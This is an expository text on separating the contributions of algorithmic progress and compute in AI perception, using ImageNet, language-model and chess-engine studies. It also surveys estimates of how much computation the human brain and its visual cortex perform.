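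Credit is easy to divide between methods and compute if better methods raise efficiency by the same factor at every scale. If physical compute grows 100-fold and methods become ten times as efficient, effective compute grows 1,000-fold. Two of those three factors of ten come from compute and one comes from methods. But some methods help large networks much more than small ones, and some help more when data is scarce. In those cases, there is no single right way to divide the credit.

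### A 1989 network with modern methods

A 2022 experiment by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy illustrates the problem. He re-created one of the zip-code readers that Yann LeCun's group built in 1989. It was similar to the network with 2,578 parameters described earlier, but it had about 9,760 and learned from 7,291 digits of 16 by 16 pixels. The original digits were probably lost, so Karpathy shrank digits from MNIST to the same size. His copy got 82 of 2,007 test digits wrong (4.1%), compared with 102 (5.0%) for the original. The original took three days to train on a Sun workstation. The copy took 90 seconds on his laptop without a GPU, about 3,000 times faster.

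Karpathy then added modern methods one at a time, keeping the network the same size. A different measure of error made the network fit its training digits perfectly but left 87 test errors. A newer rule for adjusting the weights reduced these to 72. Shifting the training digits by up to a pixel reduced them to 43, and dropout with rectified units reduced them to 32, or 1.6% of the test digits. The last two steps needed 80 passes through the training digits instead of 23, so training would have taken almost 12 days on the 1989 workstation. He checked that extra passes alone did little for the original network.

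He also tried more data, 50,000 digits instead of 7,291. The number of test errors for each combination was:

| | 7,291 digits | 50,000 digits |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of 1989 | 82 | 54 |
| Modern methods | 32 | 24 |

The changes in methods and data together removed 58 errors. If the methods change first, that removes 50 errors, and changing the data then removes 8 more. If the data change first, that removes 28, and changing the methods then removes 30 more. The split depends on the order because both changes reduce overfitting, so the first leaves less of it for the second to remove.

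Shapley values, which come from the mathematics of dividing a team's winnings among its members, settle the matter by averaging over every possible order. Here there are two:

methods: (50 + 30)/2 = 40 errors, or 69%  
data: (8 + 28)/2 = 18 errors, or 31%

With three factors there are six orders to average. The shares always add up to the total, and listing a factor first doesn't increase its share. But the average gives equal weight to every order, whether or not it could have happened. Karpathy made 100 passes through the larger set of 50,000 digits with the old methods, about 30 times as many digit presentations as in the original training. That would have taken the 1989 workstation three months, so the 1989 group could have added dropout much more easily than the larger set.

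The experiment covers only methods that help very small networks. Karpathy left out residual connections and batch normalisation because they matter mainly in much larger networks. He tried a tiny vision transformer with about the same number of parameters and amount of arithmetic as the convolutional network, but it did worse.

### Matching AlexNet with less compute

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) of OpenAI measured the efficiency factor for photographs. They trained about 15 well-known networks on ImageNet, mostly with publicly available code and little tuning, and counted the FLOP each needed to reach 79.1% top-5 accuracy, the level of their own copy of AlexNet.

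GoogLeNet, from 2014, reduced the compute needed to train a network to AlexNet's accuracy by a factor of 4.3. It did more arithmetic per image than AlexNet but needed only an eleventh as many passes through the training data. By 2019, EfficientNet-b0 had reduced the compute by a factor of 44, with half the arithmetic per pass and one twenty-second as many passes. The compute needed had therefore halved about every 16 months since AlexNet in 2012. Over the same seven years, Moore's law (a doubling every two years) would have made hardware 11 times as efficient.

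The figure of 44 depends on small choices. AlexNet came within 0.3 points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if training had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. For many of the later networks, Hernandez and Brown also shrank the training step size smoothly instead of in sudden drops. This often raised the measured gain by a factor of two to four, although it hardly affected final accuracy.

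A more serious limitation is that the count starts with the first network to reach the target, so it leaves out whatever AlexNet gained over SVMs. Nobody knows how much compute the older approach would have needed to match AlexNet, or whether any amount would have been enough. Hernandez and Brown suspected that breakthroughs of this kind reduce the compute needed by a factor of 100 or more.

They also made a rough estimate of the growth in effective compute for the largest AI projects. By OpenAI's count, the physical compute used in these projects grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Multiplying that by the 25-fold efficiency gain on ImageNet up to 2018 gives a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. They called this estimate speculative, because the largest projects of 2018 played games or processed text, and efficiency in those fields may have improved at a different rate. In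 translation, for example, they found a 61-fold efficiency gain in three years.

### A statistical model of 124 networks

In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) used published results instead of retraining networks. Their sample was 124 networks tested on ImageNet, with at most three from any one paper. They estimated each network's training compute from its design and the length of its training.

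In their statistical model, accuracy is the product of two S-shaped curves. One rises with effective compute and the other with effective data, so a shortage of either keeps accuracy low. The year of publication stands for the state of methods. Fitting the model to the sample gives a weight of 0.159 for each year since 2012 and 0.154 for the logarithm of physical compute. A year of better methods was therefore worth as much as multiplying compute by

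e^(0.159/0.154) ≈ 2.8.

To see how certain this was, Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the model to 100 random resamplings of the data. On average, the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 25 months. Over seven years, that interval corresponds to methods becoming anywhere from ten times to two million times as efficient. Hernandez and Brown's factor of 44 is well inside that range. Erdil and Besiroglu found no clear sign that methods had also reduced the need for data.

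Erdil and Besiroglu then used Shapley values to divide the credit for the improvement between pairs of well-known networks:

| Comparison | Methods | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) to ResNet-50 (2015) | 65% | 35% | no change |
| AlexNet (2012) to ViT-Huge (2020) | 44% | 44% | 12% |
| ResNet-50 (2015) to ViT-Huge (2020) | 35% | 43% | 21% |

Across all the pairs compared, methods were credited with 25% to 71% of the improvement and compute with 29% to 50%. Methods mattered most in the early years, which is consistent with the role of residual connections in the contest results up to 2015.

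These shares divide up the accuracies the model predicts, so they are only as reliable as the model. Erdil and Besiroglu warned that quite different settings fitted the data almost equally well. They also assumed a constant pace of improvement because they had too few early networks to test alternatives. "Methods" here means everything that changed over time except compute and the number of images.

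### Gains that grow with scale

Erdil and Besiroglu also worked on *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which followed up the ImageNet study with one on text. It examined 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still combines that figure with the nine months for ImageNet in a single estimate of the pace of progress.

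If methods improved at this pace, they would become about 20,000 times as efficient in ten years. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the innovations responsible. They trained small language models, removed one modern component at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains gave a factor of 21.7, but all the components together reduced compute by a factor of only 7.9, because their benefits overlapped.

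The rest of the gain seems to come from methods that help more as networks grow. The most important was the switch from the LSTM, an older network that reads text one word at a time, to the transformer. A modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the trend for notable models in 2023, and estimated that even the first transformers would need 352 times less compute than LSTMs at that scale. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger network and more text reduced the requirement by a further factor of 3.7. They estimated that all innovations together reduced it by a factor of 3,360, and these two accounted for 88% of that reduction on a logarithmic scale.

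The extrapolation extends far beyond the test networks, none of which had more than 29 million parameters, and a small error in the slope of the LSTM's curve would change the result a lot. But the small-scale measurements alone show that there is no single efficiency factor. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better methods may have increased efficiency only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's law.

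Residual connections are a similar example. On ImageNet, they helped a 34-layer network but barely helped an 18-layer one, so a researcher with only enough compute to train 18 layers would have measured almost no benefit.

Scale dependence also means that methods can seem to improve when nobody has invented anything. If researchers train the same transformer with more compute every year, its efficiency factor relative to an LSTM with the same budget rises each year, even though the transformer is no more efficient than it was the year before.

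Later work has widened the range of estimates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that efficiency in AI generally improves by a factor of two to six a year, and *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared pairs of models with similar abilities and got factors from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10, though its authors consider the method quite unreliable. Even estimates that agree may do so by accident. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* examines three that all imply a halving time of six to eight months, and argues that they measure different things, since two concern the cost of training and the third concerns the cost of running a finished model.

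Some of what these studies count as better methods may be better data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) describes a test that combined old and new language model designs, from GPT-2 (2019) to the much more recent OLMo-2, with old and new collections of text. The newer collections were larger and more carefully filtered. Most of the improvement came from the text, though Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that work on the models hardly mattered. Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* accepts that "algorithmic progress" may be a misnomer for this reason, and adds that some estimates could change by almost a factor of ten under different assumptions.

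These effects are probably easier to separate for image recognition, at least up to 2015. The ImageNet contest's training set stayed the same, so the gain from AlexNet to ResNet-50 can't have come from better data.

### Old programs on new machines, and the reverse

Patel and Han's test is a cross-test, in which researchers swap old and new components. Researchers can do the same with software and hardware by running an old program on a new machine and a new program on an old machine. They have done this with programs that solve large planning problems. According to a study that Erdil and Besiroglu cite, computers became about 20 times faster between 2001 and 2020, while better methods made the programs nine times faster on one class of problem and about 50 times faster on another.

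Chess is a good subject for cross-tests because old programs still exist and researchers can compare programs' strength on the Elo rating scale. (A player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score about 64%.) In July 2021, after a discussion with the forecaster Carl Shulman, the AI researcher Paul Christiano offered up to $10,000 for a convincing pair of experiments. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (Christiano, 2021) proposed measuring how little compute a new program needs to beat an old one running at its usual speed, and how much compute an old program needs to beat a new one running at its usual speed.

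He expected the answers to differ because the first test measures improvements that would have been useful all along, while the second also includes adaptations to new hardware, which help only on a fast machine. A single number for "software progress" combines both kinds of change.

A contributor called Hippke had already done much of the first test. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, he slowed down Stockfish 8, a leading free chess program, until it played no better than Garry Kasparov, the world champion of the 1990s. It reached that level at 68 million instructions per second, about the speed of a good home computer from 1994. In 1997 IBM had needed a supercomputer to beat Kasparov. Better software had therefore reduced the compute needed by a factor of 100 to 1,000, equivalent to slightly more than ten years of hardware progress. The advantage was smaller on even older machines, because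 no program can do much with so little computation.

For the second test, Hippke first ran Rebel 6, a strong program of the 1990s, against the current Stockfish. Rebel 6 lost all 1,000 games, so the match could not show how much weaker it was. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021) then compares two versions of Stockfish, from 2013 and 2021. The older version needed 32 times as much compute to match the newer one, while home computers had become only eight times faster. The eightfold speed-up was worth 189 Elo points, while the gap between the two versions was 379 points on an independent rating list and 631 in Stockfish's own tests.

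Hippke concluded that compute explained 30 to 50% of the progress. But those ratings compare the two versions on equal hardware, so the 189 points should be added to the gap rather than counted as part of it, which makes compute's share of the combined gain 23 to 33%. Either way, software mattered more in those eight years. Another study that Erdil and Besiroglu cite found hardware about twice as important as software over the longer history of computer chess.

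That December, in an online debate about AI forecasts, Christiano used Hippke's results to show why such findings conflict. Modern software would have won the 1995 world computer championship with about 50 times less compute than the winner used. Modern hardware would have let someone win it for less than a thousandth of what the winner spent on compute. Hardware had therefore contributed more to reaching the 1995 level of play, but software had contributed far more to reaching the 2015 level, because the old programs gained so little from extra speed that almost no amount of it would have got them there.

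An invented example shows how the target changes the answer. Suppose that two methods improve with compute, C, at the same rate but have different floors:

old method: error = 20% + 80%/√C  
new method: error = 5% + 80%/√C

| Target error | Compute, old method | Compute, new method | Efficiency factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 16 | 5.2 | 3 |
| 25% | 256 | 16 | 16 |
| 21% | 6,400 | 25 | 256 |
| 20% | impossible | 28 | no limit |

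The methods are the same in every row, but the new one can look three times as good as the old or infinitely better, depending on the row. Erdil and Besiroglu found the same effect in their model of ImageNet, where the compute needed for 60% top-1 accuracy halved every 7.7 months and the compute needed for 88% halved every three weeks. The second figure is an extrapolation far beyond the accuracy of early networks. Hernandez and Brown compared actual training runs and found halving times of 16 months at AlexNet's level and 17 months at ResNet-50's.

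The debate was mainly about how to forecast AI, and the two sides interpreted this sort of evidence differently. Shulman argued that the studies, taken together, showed hardware driving more of the improvement than software. A critic asked whether he really believed that SVMs could match modern image classifiers if given more compute. Another participant replied that each method has a range in which extra compute helps, and that new methods mostly extend this range. In his view, most of the gain should count as hardware progress, even though the new methods made it possible.

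By 2011, hand-designed features were probably close to the lowest error rate they could reach on ImageNet. The improvement in 2012 required both neural networks and GPUs, so how to divide the credit between them is a matter of convention.

Chess may also be a poor guide to perception. One commenter on Christiano's proposal pointed out that computer chess had improved through many small tricks over decades. A field that improves so steadily for so long almost by definition has no sudden jump like the one in 2012.

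### Compute also pays for finding methods

All these calculations count methods separately from compute, but researchers find new methods by running experiments, which require compute. A team can test hundreds of ideas in a year if it can train a network overnight, but only four if each test takes three months. Some of the improvement that a Shapley calculation attributes to methods is therefore indirectly due to cheap hardware.

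*Moore's Law and AGI Timelines* (2017) reports that in 2013 the economist Robin Hanson noted that algorithms and hardware had improved at similar rates in several fields. He thought the most likely reason was that better hardware led to better algorithms. The post gives the rectified linear unit as an example. Theory had favoured smooth curves, but researchers found by experiment that this simpler unit worked better. The post also suggests that the similar rates may be partly an illusion, because people rarely study algorithms in fields where progress has stopped.

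Scale dependence strengthens the connection between compute and methods, because a test on a small computer can't show the benefit of a method that helps only large networks. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that a limit on compute would slow the discovery of new methods as well as their use. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may also have developed methods suited to large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. With a fixed supply of compute, they might have looked for and found methods that work well on small machines.

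Better methods also helped to cause the growth in hardware budgets after 2012, because AlexNet's success persuaded companies to spend much more on compute. The number of people working on AI rose at the same time. When money, people and compute all rise together, researchers cannot reliably use a statistical model to identify which of them produced the new ideas.

The direction of influence is easier to determine for the years before 2012. Spending on video games funded the improvement in GPUs, so progress in neural networks can't have caused it. If the two were connected in that period, hardware must have influenced methods. But this doesn't show how many of the new methods researchers would have found on slower machines.

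### How much a lack of compute held perception back

The percentages in these studies can't settle the constraint claim, that machine perception before about 2010 lacked compute more than ideas. The ImageNet studies start from AlexNet, so they describe progress after the constraint had eased. It would count against the claim if later methods could train a network to 2012 accuracy on a 1990s computer, and the studies' efficiency factors allow a rough version of that test.

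Training AlexNet took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The methods of 2019 could match its performance with 44 times less computation, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A 1989 workstation doing a million FLOP per second would still have needed 340 years, so no method found by 2019 would have made training on photographs practical on it. A good computer of the late 1990s was perhaps 5,000 times slower than AlexNet's two graphics cards. It would have needed 75 years to train AlexNet, but less than two years to match it with the methods of 2019. Using those methods, twenty such machines could have finished in about a month if they shared the work perfectly.

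In theory, a well-equipped laboratory in 1999 could have matched AlexNet if it had known what researchers knew 20 years later and had a million labelled photographs. This weakens the hardware hypothesis for the last decade before the jump, when better ideas could in principle have replaced most of the missing hardware. But EfficientNet's design came partly from an automated search, in which a program trains and compares many candidate networks. Nobody in 1999 had enough computing power to run that search, and researchers found most of the other improvements by experimenting with networks too large for the computers of that time.

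For small images of digits, a lack of ideas limited progress more than a lack of compute, even in 1989. Karpathy's changes removed about 60% of the errors and would have added only nine days to the training time of LeCun's group. More compute also helped with digits, since Cireşan and colleagues halved the error on MNIST using a GPU and old methods. The claim that compute was the constraint is therefore strongest for photographs, where no known method would have been enough before the late 1990s. After that, a lack of compute held the field back mainly by making the right methods impractical to discover.

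## How much computation the brain uses for perception

To test the threshold claim, which ties human-level skill to brain-level computation, researchers need an estimate of how much computation the relevant nervous tissue performs. They can't work this out from a design, as engineers can for a chip, so they have compared parts of the brain with programs that do a similar job, counted the signals between neurons, simulated single neurons, and calculated how much computation the brain's energy supply could support. Their estimates for the whole brain range from about 10¹² to more than 10²¹ operations per second.

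### Moravec's retina calculation

The best-known estimate starts from the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It has about 100 million neurons, and about a million fibres carry its output through the optic nerve to the brain. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) treats each fibre as signalling either an edge or motion in one small patch of the image. At an edge, brightness changes from one point to the next; with motion, it changes from one moment to the next.

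Robot vision programs detect edges and motion too, and they took about 100 computer instructions for each detection. The retina seems to process about ten images per second, so a computer doing the same job would need

10⁶ detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10⁹ instructions per second = 1,000 MIPS.

Moravec took the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina. That gives

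1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

An instruction may be an addition, a comparison or a fetch from memory, so this is only roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The steps also differ a lot in how well the evidence supports them:

| Step | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fibres in the optic nerve | 1 million | anatomical counts |
| Work done per fibre | one edge or motion detection | simplification |
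| Images per second | 10 | roughly the rate at which people stop seeing separate frames, though they notice flicker up to about 50 |
| Instructions per detection | 100 | experience with robot vision programs |
| Size of brain relative to retina | 100,000 | rough measurement of size, plus a guess that computation scales with it |

The last step, scaling up from the retina to the whole brain, affects the estimate most. Moravec described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, so its volume is at most 0.05 cubic centimetres and the brain's is at least 30,000 times as large. But he also said the brain has 100 billion neurons, only 1,000 times as many as the retina. Scaling by neurons would cut his total to 1 million MIPS.

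The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and reviewed this and other methods in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He found that the brain uses about 4,000 times as much energy as the retina and has up to a million times as many synapses, the connections between neurons. Moravec defended scaling by size, arguing that the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Anders Sandberg, who studies brain emulation, preferred to count neurons because the retina and the brain have different structures. With ratios from 1,000 to a million, the same retina calculation gives an estimate of 1 million to 1 billion MIPS for the brain.

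Moravec's figure for the retina may also be too low. Retinas anticipate the path of a moving object, signal when an expected flash fails to appear, and adapt to light levels that vary about a billionfold over a day. Neural networks that predict how retinal cells respond to natural images would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for a whole retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Carlsmith gave these networks little weight because nobody had shown that they needed to be so large. Some image classifiers take in bigger pictures, and find edges and name objects, with about 10¹⁰ FLOP per second.

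Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov, examined 200 million positions per second, and ordinary chess programs used about 16,000 instructions per position. Deep Blue was therefore equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But the modern program in Hippke's test needed only 68 MIPS to match Kasparov, less than a millionth of the brain figure. Moravec's result depended on the chess software of 1997, so it is poor evidence about brains.

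The same objection applies in principle to the 100 instructions per edge. A known program can do the job with that much computing, but a better program might need less. Moravec accepted that his figure was for very efficient software. It works out to only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. So in *Power and Presence* (1998), he called the total "100 million MIPS of efficient computation".

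### A ladder of vision tasks

Moravec also listed what computers of different speeds could see, based on thirty years of work in computer vision:

| Speed (MIPS) | Task |
|---|---|
| 1 | following a white line or spot on a mottled background |
| 10 | following complex grey patches, as in guided missiles |
| 100 | following roads, as the self-driving van Navlab did |
| 1,000 | rough three-dimensional awareness of surroundings |
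| 10,000 | finding three-dimensional objects in clutter |

Robots already did the first three in real time, but the last was an extrapolation from programs that picked parts out of a bin. Those programs took about an hour at 10 MIPS, or about 36 billion instructions. At 10,000 MIPS they would take about 3.6 seconds.

By Moravec's conversion, 100 MIPS corresponds to the nervous system of a housefly and 10,000 MIPS to ten human retinas, or a ten-thousandth of the brain. His list of tasks at each level of computing power doesn't include naming whatever object appears in a photograph, which ImageNet later tested. Moravec wrote that his data became sparse at 10,000 MIPS because careers were too short and computer memories too small for more elaborate experiments.

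He noticed that methods changed as computers got faster. The best programs at 1 MIPS were carefully written by hand, but those at 100 MIPS evaluated so many possibilities that a learning program could set their parameters better than a programmer. Text readers, for example, relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters at around 10 MIPS, and could learn unusual typefaces from examples above 100 MIPS. In speech, a 1992 system called Sphinx II learned its word detectors from hundreds of hours of recordings. It ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of signal-processing circuits, and could recognize several thousand words from any speaker of English.

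The ladder is a useful record of what the programs of its time needed, but it is weak evidence for the threshold claim because it includes no measurements of how much neural tissue an animal uses to follow a line or find an object in clutter.

### Counting spikes

A neuron signals by sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, along a fibre that branches to many synapses. At each synapse, the spike makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. Researchers often estimate the brain's computation by multiplying the number of synapses by the average rate at which spikes reach each one, and by the number of operations needed to reproduce a spike's effect at a synapse.

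Carlsmith's estimate assumes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. Many earlier estimates assumed 10 or even 100, but the brain's energy use makes such rates unlikely. One study calculated that an average of 1.8 spikes per second in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

The simplest model of a spike's effect is a single addition, in which the strength of the synapse changes the receiving neuron's voltage. Carlsmith allowed up to 100 FLOP to cover complications such as the way the effect fades over time. The estimate is then

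(10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵) synapses × (0.1 to 1) spikes per second × (1 to 100) FLOP = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

The estimate also has to include the computation that determines when each neuron fires. Standard models of firing take between 100 and a million FLOP per second per neuron, which for 10¹¹ neurons gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, the same range as before. Carlsmith thought that learning and the brain's slower chemical signals would probably not push the total higher, though he called learning one of the largest uncertainties.

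The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that a synapse requires no computation while no spike arrives. A simulation that updated every synapse each millisecond would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, even at one operation per update.

Carlsmith found the reasons to expect a lower figure more persuasive. Neurons are noisy, and many seem to carry the same information. In one study, about ten variables could describe the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons. Counting parts can also greatly overstate how much a machine computes. The V100, a GPU for data centres, has about 20 billion transistors that switch about a billion times per second. Someone who didn't know how it worked and counted one FLOP each time a transistor switched would estimate 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, but it can do only about 10¹⁴.

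Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second was more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and that there was less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ was necessary. He compared the task to counting the bricks in an old bridge to find out how many a new one needs. The same number would be enough, but a better design might use fewer. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) summarises his findings as a range from 10¹⁵ to 10²¹, which makes his best guess and a likely upper limit look like equally good estimates.

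*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses a figure of 10¹⁶ FLOP per second for the brain, with a tenfold margin either way, but says the question has "no canonical answer". Copying a brain in biological detail could take far more computation than matching its abilities. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) calls the hardware needs of such copies "radically uncertain" and cites an earlier range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP per second.

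### Imitating one neuron

The estimates vary so widely partly because researchers disagree about how much happens inside a neuron. A neuron receives its inputs on branches called dendrites. *Local processors*, a review of research on dendrites, explains that inputs far apart in time or space usually add together, but several arriving within milliseconds and microns of each other can set off a spike in the branch itself. A branch can therefore respond to a particular pattern of inputs.

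One way to measure this complexity is to find the smallest artificial network that behaves like one neuron. In 2003 Panayiota Poirazi and colleagues found that a network with two layers, one for the branches and one for the cell body, explained 94% of the variation in the output of a detailed simulated neuron, compared with 82% for a single layer. *Dendrites and Efficiency* points out that such early studies predicted only average firing rates.

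In *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023), Beniaguev, Segev and London tried to predict something harder, the timing of individual spikes to the millisecond. They fed random inputs to a detailed simulation of a large cortical neuron and trained neural networks to predict its output. The networks needed five to eight layers. The simulated neuron had NMDA receptors, whose effect depends on the local voltage and lasts relatively long. When the researchers removed these receptors, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

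Carlsmith calculates that their seven-layer network takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second for one neuron. Multiplying by 10¹¹ neurons gives 2 × 10²¹ for the brain, 20,000 times the top of the range from counting spikes. That figure is too high, because about 80% of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement, and most of those are tiny cells with few synapses. Counting only the cortex's 16 billion neurons gives about 3 × 10²⁰.

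The size of the network also depends on its design. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* describes a similar network with 31 million parameters, against 9.2 million for the seven-layer one, mainly because it divided time into steps of 0.2 milliseconds instead of 1 millisecond. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) describes a much smaller model, with built-in slowly fading memories and branch-like groups of inputs, that matched the same kind of simulated neuron with a few thousand parameters. If each of 5,000 parameters is used in one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, one neuron needs 10⁷ FLOP per second and the cortex needs 1.6 × 10¹⁷. This rough conversion puts the estimate back near the top of Carlsmith's range.

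Even that could be far more than perception requires. Carlsmith noted that predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, but a hurricane can't do everything a supercomputer can. If most of the brain's work depends on average firing rates, much of the computation in these models reproduces details that don't matter for recognising a face. Even for insects, the estimate depends heavily on the level of detail. *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (2018) estimates that a fruit fly's brain needs 10⁹ FLOP per second if one counts spikes and synapses, but 1.2 × 10¹⁵ with detailed models of its neurons.

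### Limits from energy and communication

Physics offers a ceiling that does not depend on knowing how neurons work. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at temperature T uses at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At body temperature, this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most

20 / (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

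If each FLOP erases at least one bit, an ideal computer with the brain's energy supply could do no more than 7 × 10²¹ FLOP per second. Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith's summary of his review, adds that the limit would be about 10¹⁹ with the multiplication circuits of current chips. The limit might not hold for the brain, because the brain need not work by operations that resemble FLOP, and in theory a machine can compute while erasing very few bits. Still, most of the experts Carlsmith asked about it thought the computation needed to match the brain was far below the limit.

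Another approach compares how fast information moves within brains and computers. The research group AI Impacts estimated the brain's rate of communication and multiplied it by the ratio of computation to communication in eight supercomputers, which gave 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Paul Christiano made a similar comparison with a single V100 GPU and got 10¹⁴ or less. Both estimates depend almost entirely on the assumption that brains and computers have similar ratios of computation to communication.

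### The share used for seeing and hearing

Only part of the brain handles perception, so the relevant figure is the size of that part. The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. A 1995 count put it at about 300 million neurons, but later counts in chimpanzees suggest that the human number could be up to ten times higher. Carlsmith therefore estimated that V1 has 0.3 to 3% of the brain's neurons. For the whole visual cortex he used 1 to 10%, which he called a ballpark figure.

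Neuron counts probably understate vision's share of the brain's computation, because the cerebellum has most of the brain's neurons but only about a tenth of its mass. Carlsmith's estimate of 1 to 10 billion visual neurons is about 6 to 60% of the neurons in the cortex. If the cortex does about 80% of the brain's computation, in line with its share of the mass, and its neurons contribute equally, vision's share is 5 to 50%. The upper end is surely too high, since visual areas are unusually dense with neurons and Carlsmith doubted that they contain more than half of the cortex's neurons.

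| Estimate for the whole brain (operations per second) | Visual cortex at 1–10% | Visual cortex at 5–50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (bottom of Carlsmith's range) | 10¹¹–10¹² | 5 × 10¹¹–5 × 10¹² |
| 10¹⁴ (Moravec) | 10¹²–10¹³ | 5 × 10¹²–5 × 10¹³ |
| 10¹⁵ (Carlsmith's best guess) | 10¹³–10¹⁴ | 5 × 10¹³–5 × 10¹⁴ |
| 10¹⁷ (top of Carlsmith's range) | 10¹⁵–10¹⁶ | 5 × 10¹⁵–5 × 10¹⁶ |

The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 500,000. Most of that range comes from uncertainty in the whole-brain figure, so a better count of visual neurons would narrow it only a little.

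A modern image classifier uses less computation than any entry in the table. EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10⁹ FLOP per image and misclassifies about 5% of ImageNet's test images. People can recognise about ten images per second, and EfficientNet-B2 would use about 10¹⁰ FLOP per second at that rate.

But the visual cortex also judges depth, follows motion, guides movement and keeps learning. In one experiment on monkeys, the image shown explained more than 15% of the variation in firing for only about half of the recorded V1 neurons. To allow for this, Carlsmith assumed that 1% of the visual cortex's capacity goes into this kind of image classification, and that a network as good at it as people are would need 100 times as much computation as EfficientNet-B2. These assumptions give an estimate of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second for the brain. He described both as made up, so the estimate's agreement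 with his other results only weakly supports those results.

No equally usable estimate exists for the share of the brain's neurons used in hearing. Each 1% of the brain would account for 10¹³ FLOP per second at Carlsmith's best guess, or 10¹¹ to 10¹⁵ across his range. Methods based on average spike rates may also work less well for hearing than for sight. Neurons in an owl's auditory system can detect timing differences of less than ten microseconds, which a simulation in millisecond steps would miss.

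Machine speech recognition takes much less computation. Eric Drexler estimated that Deep Speech 2, a Baidu system that approaches human accuracy at transcription, needs about 10⁹ FLOP per second to keep up with one speaker. Some evidence suggests that such networks process sound as brains do. *Deep neural networks explain spiking activity in auditory cortex* reports that, at most recording sites in squirrel monkeys, the inner layers of networks trained to recognise speech predicted neural activity better than a standard model based on sound frequencies. At some sites, they explained nearly all the variation that any model could explain. Since monkeys don't transcribe speech, the similarity probably lies in the earlier stages of hearing.

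### Running a brain, raising one and evolving one

All these estimates are rates for a brain that has already learned to see, so they should be compared with the computation a neural network uses for inference. The comparison is inexact because a brain keeps learning while it runs, and a deployed network usually doesn't.

The counterpart of training is the computation a brain does while it learns. By the age of six, a child has been awake for about 100 million seconds. If the visual cortex does 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the total is

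(10¹³ to 10¹⁴) × 10⁸ = 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP.

That is at least 2,000 times the computation used to train AlexNet. A whole brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would perform about 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 years. These totals are as uncertain as the rates behind them, and they overstate the computation used for learning because they include everything a child's visual cortex does.

Children also start with a visual system that evolution has shaped. Suppose, for illustration, that a billion of our ancestors were alive at every moment of the past 500 million years, each with a brain as powerful as a fruit fly's (10⁹ FLOP per second). Their brains would have done about 10³⁴ FLOP, ten billion times as much as one human brain does in 30 years. Small animals have far larger populations, so the true total could be much higher.

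Little of the brain's wiring for perception can be inherited in finished form. Moravec pointed out that an insect's genome has room to specify the connections of all its neurons, but that the human genome has only a few billion bits, too few to do the same for 100 billion neurons. Evolution must have supplied mainly a general layout and rules for learning, and experience shapes much of the rest.

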